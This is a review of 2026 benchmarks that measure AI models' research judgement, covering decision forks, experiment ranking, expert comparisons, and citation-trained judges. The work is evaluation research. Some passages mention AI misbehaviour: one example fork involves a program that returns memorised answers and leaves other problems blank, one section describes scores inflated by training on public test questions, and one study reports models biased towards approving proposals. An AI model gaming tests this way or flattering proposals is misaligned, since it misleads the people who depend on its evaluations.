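Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used outcomes to measure this judgement in *The Tasteful Agent*. They collected 2,677 attempts by AI agents at programming tasks and 1,132 at AI research tasks, then had GPT-5.6 Sol look for "decision forks", points where an agent could have taken two directions, one of which worked out better. In some forks, two attempts at the same task diverged and only one succeeded. In others, called detours, a single agent took a wrong direction, ran into a failure and recovered with a different approach. The model being tested sees the task, the work up to the fork and a neutral description of each direction, then picks one.

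In one detour, an agent had to find a formula linking five columns of numbers to a sixth. It noticed that 1/X4 came close and that the remaining error depended on X3. It could then fit a straight line to that error or try functions of X3 such as cosine. The agent fitted the line, which failed, and later found that 1/X4 + cos X3 matched all 1,000 rows.

Many proposed forks made bad questions, so four other models screened them. These models first saw only the two directions, without the task. If all four picked the right one, Pan and colleagues discarded the question because its wording gave the answer away. One such question offered a choice between a general method and a program that returned three memorised answers and left every other problem blank.

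The four models then saw the full record, including the outcomes, and a question was kept only if they all agreed with its answer. This removed undecidable cases. In one, an agent was trying to fool an image classifier. One method had worked 80% of the time in early tests and the other 43%, but the answer key listed the weaker method as correct because the stronger one later ran out of time. The task had not mentioned a time limit, so a model with good judgement would have been marked wrong. Of 4,657 proposed forks, 502 became questions.

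Two people also reviewed 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had rejected. They agreed with the answer key in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference. This supports the key, but it doesn't measure how well people would do on the test, because the reviewers had already seen the outcomes.

Each of the 14 models tested saw every question twice, with the directions in opposite orders, and had to be right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that guessed but chose the same direction both times would score 50%. With programming and research weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 59.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.5% and Claude Opus 5 with 55.5%. Scores fell steeply when the deciding evidence came later.

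| When the right choice becomes clear | Questions | Average of 14 models (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A decisive fact is already visible | 158 | 62.3 | 79.7 |
| The hints so far are enough | 219 | 42.9 | 57.5 |
| After the next step | 56 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
| After more work | 69 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

More reasoning made little difference to accuracy. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2.

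These scores probably understate how often models choose well in ordinary work. The first filter removes easy questions, and about two-thirds of the remaining questions are detours, where an agent had already chosen badly. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced all the programming attempts, so GPT-5.5 was partly tested on decisions that it or GPT-5.4 had got wrong. This selection could push scores below chance even if the models' judgement were fairly good. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions on which it narrowly came first, so its lead needs checking with questions from another source.

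### Running every experiment

Research requires thinking of options as well as choosing between them. Kanke gave seven recent papers on language processing to six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. For each paper, an agent proposed five experiments that needed few resources, set a threshold that each result had to pass, estimated the chance of passing and ranked the experiments by how much they deserved pursuing. Researchers normally don't learn what a rejected experiment would have shown, so a separate agent attempted all five, including the one ranked last.

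Each model worked alone and as a team of copies, which produced 415 experiments in all. According to panels of language models, 194 were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

The agents' rankings were only slightly informative. The experiment an agent ranked first was the one that the auditors, three language models, valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment did better by three percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

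Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the result passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 after a pass and 0.49 after a failure, and lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as accurately. The agent's search of the literature and the paper's code had given it no measurable advantage.

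Passing is also a poor measure of an experiment's worth, because the agents set their own thresholds. Four agents tested the same hypothesis about one paper, and all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests, and they passed in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the two Claude models. But they proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways, so rewarding passes would have favoured more cautious research.

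The study had no human researchers for comparison. The auditors also knew the results when they judged an experiment's value, and they ranked sound experiments higher if the experiments had passed, mostly because the evidence was clearer. The experiment they ranked highest may therefore not have been the best choice before the results were known.

### When results come back quickly

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares 20 models with human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carries them out in every case, so programming skill matters less. The researchers recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt as the baseline.

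The measure of judgement was how much computing time the expert and the model each needed to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average and the experts' cost $9,123.

Feedback may help explain why this result is so much better than the weak scores on forks. A model in Jaffe and Sherburn's test gets a score after each experiment and can drop a bad idea, whereas a model at a fork chooses once without feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring method and results on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The lower figure is also unfair to the model because it was compared with experts who could see their scores.

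The test also supplies the research problem, so it does not measure the ability to choose what is worth studying. An AI reviewer found no wholly invented component in 540 of the models' submissions or in the experts' submissions, so this result does not distinguish the models from the experts. The strongest experts were better at telling whether an improvement was real. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

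### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations from other researchers as their standard. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates, rewarding each correct answer.

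On 1,000 new pairs, the study's best judge was right in both orders 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. Random guessing would again score 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, a difference that could be due to chance. The study compared the judge only with other models, so it is unclear how well experienced researchers would do.

The judge also scored 83.1% on papers published after those it had trained on, so it had learned something general. But in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue that citations reflect how visible authors and laboratories are, the prestige of journals and conferences, and researchers' networks more than a paper's quality.

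Tong and colleagues tested some of these explanations. They compared papers linked to the same computer scientist and published in the same quarter and subfield, and separately compared papers on very similar topics. Training still improved the accuracy of the two models they tested by 8 to 12 points. The judge had therefore learned more than which laboratories are famous or which broad topics are fashionable.

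The judge's accuracy also rose on two other measures, from 76.8% to 88.5% on peer-review scores from a machine-learning conference and from 78.1% to 86.3% on Altmetric scores, which summarise online attention. The peer-review gain suggests that the judge tracks merit, because reviewers are supposed to assess the work itself, while the Altmetric gain suggests that it tracks popularity. Both gains could occur if the judge had mainly learned what makes an abstract look important. A stronger test would use cases in which merit and popularity conflict, such as a famous result that later failed to replicate paired with a sound one that few people noticed.

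### Comparing proposals with later papers

A model may recognise promising work without being able to propose it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared these proposals with papers published between January and August 2026. The models were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, so the study did not test the leading models.

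A language model checked whether each human paper had a counterpart among the most similar proposals on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer matches counted for more, with a weight of

−log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that point. If a quarter of papers share their problem with another paper, a matching problem has a weight of 2. If one in 16 shares its approach, a matching approach has a weight of 4.

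This measure has no natural chance level, so Zhong and colleagues used the similarity of the human papers to one another as the baseline. Those papers scored only 11% to 14% on ideas, because researchers rarely do quite the same thing. The models reached 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

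The models matched people's choice of problem and motivation much more often than their choice of approach. In one paper, for example, human researchers addressed the delay when a large model has to fetch some of its parts from slower memory. They retrained the model to reuse parts it had fetched recently. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need.

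A proposal that nobody pursued could still be a good idea. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without being told which were which. The proposals averaged 38.5 out of 100 overall and the papers 49.5. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities, but the support for this is mixed. Unmatched proposals scored lower than matched ones for expected success (46.6 against 54.2) but almost the same overall (37.9 against 39.2). Across models, matching was a poor guide to quality, possibly because vague proposals are easier to match. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and received the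 highest, 46.9, close to that of the human papers.

The comparison also favoured the human papers. Researchers usually test their ideas before publishing and drop the ones that fail, while the models had not tested theirs. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so any dislike of AI writing could have lowered the scores.

Models came closer to researchers' choices when they only had to recognise them. Trehan and Chopra described the goals and results of 19 recent papers to eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 80 comparisons, the models chose between a next step that the paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. With the two options shown in both orders, models picked the recommended step both times in 45.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of comparisons. Random guessing would do so in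 25%.

In a small pilot, ten people picked the authors' step 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order. The models score between 55% and 76% on the same scale if a choice that changed with the order counts as half right. The people did no better than several of the models, though they answered only 23 of the 80 questions and most were not senior researchers. The authors' step is also not necessarily the best one, since at least four models consistently preferred the alternative in 24 of the 80 pairs.

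### What experts approve

Experts' preferences must be collected carefully before they can serve as an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the preferences they held with strong confidence, agreement with a different pair of researchers rose to 68%.

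The final benchmark has 92 comparisons, all between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of the answers. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, where chance is 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

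Agreement among experts does not show that the preferred research would have worked, since nobody carried it out. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time to read the literature might have changed both the answer key and the models' scores.

An expert can also judge the narrower question of whether a proposal's method is sound. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 1,099 real research proposals, with labels based on reviewers' comments and separate expert judgements on 327 of them. They tested 12 leading models, which Kanke describes as strongly biased towards approval. A model with that bias would be of little use in deciding which proposals to reject.

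### Where the benchmark leaders stand

General ability clearly helps with some of these decisions. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the multipliers of each period's best models closely followed their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But those models ranged from GPT-4, with a multiplier of 0.03, to Claude Opus 5.5. As with preferences, a close relationship over such a wide range is weak evidence of which of today's leading models has the best judgement. The estimates for the top models also have wide margins of error.

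The relationship was weaker when models had to choose a direction. Among 11 models, Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between scores for choosing directions and scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.89. With a correlation of 0.63, the two measures would rank about 72% of pairs of models in the same order. GPT-5.5 was eighth of the 11 on SWE-bench Verified but second at choosing directions. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified may explain some of the disagreement.

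In Kanke's study, about three out of five experiments proposed by the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one out of five for the two smaller models. The larger models' ranking varied by paper. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agent tasks, scored near chance on the safety proposals. Epoch AI likewise found that leading models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts at research tasks. A high benchmark score therefore seems much more informative when a model can test its choices quickly than when it must choose without feedback.

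### Training against the tests

Goodhart's law applies to all these measures once developers start training on them. Pan and colleagues gave a copy of Qwen3.6-27B the right answers, had it explain them, and trained another copy to reason in the same way without seeing the answers. The trained model chose correctly 92.9% of the time on the questions used in training, but only 62.4% on questions from new tasks, which was still an improvement on 42.7% before training. Since the questions are public, a developer who trained on them could report a score about 30 points too high.

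The better judgement also seemed useful in practice. Written advice from the trained model raised an agent's success rate on 41 new programming tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%, while advice that was always correct raised it to 39.0%. But earlier attempts at the same tasks had shown which decisions would matter, and an agent facing an unfamiliar task would not have that information. The researchers also did not compare the trained model's advice with the untrained model's, so the training may account for only part of the improvement.

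Trehan and Chopra's test would be easy to exploit. In 80% of the pairs, the step the authors recommended was more similar to the description of their paper than the other step was. A program that used no judgement and always picked the more similar text would therefore beat every model Trehan and Chopra tested.

Tong and colleagues used a citation-trained judge to train another model to propose research ideas. Three language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Training with an ordinary model as judge already achieved 73.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on citations. No one carried out the ideas, and the models that compared them may share the judge's tendency to favour abstracts that merely sound important.

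Zhong and colleagues plan to keep comparing proposals with newly published papers, which no model can memorise in advance. A developer could still train a model to propose safe, popular ideas. The comparison would also become partly circular if AI systems wrote more of the papers.

Jaffe and Sherburn's test is harder to exploit because the tasks are private and the final score comes from hidden data. A model cannot raise its score by making a plan sound convincing, though practice on similar tasks could raise the score without making the model better at choosing problems. Kanke's method can produce new tests for only about $15 to $24 per set of five experiments. However, its judgements of value come from language models, so developers could train agents to get high ratings from them unless human researchers checked the verdicts.
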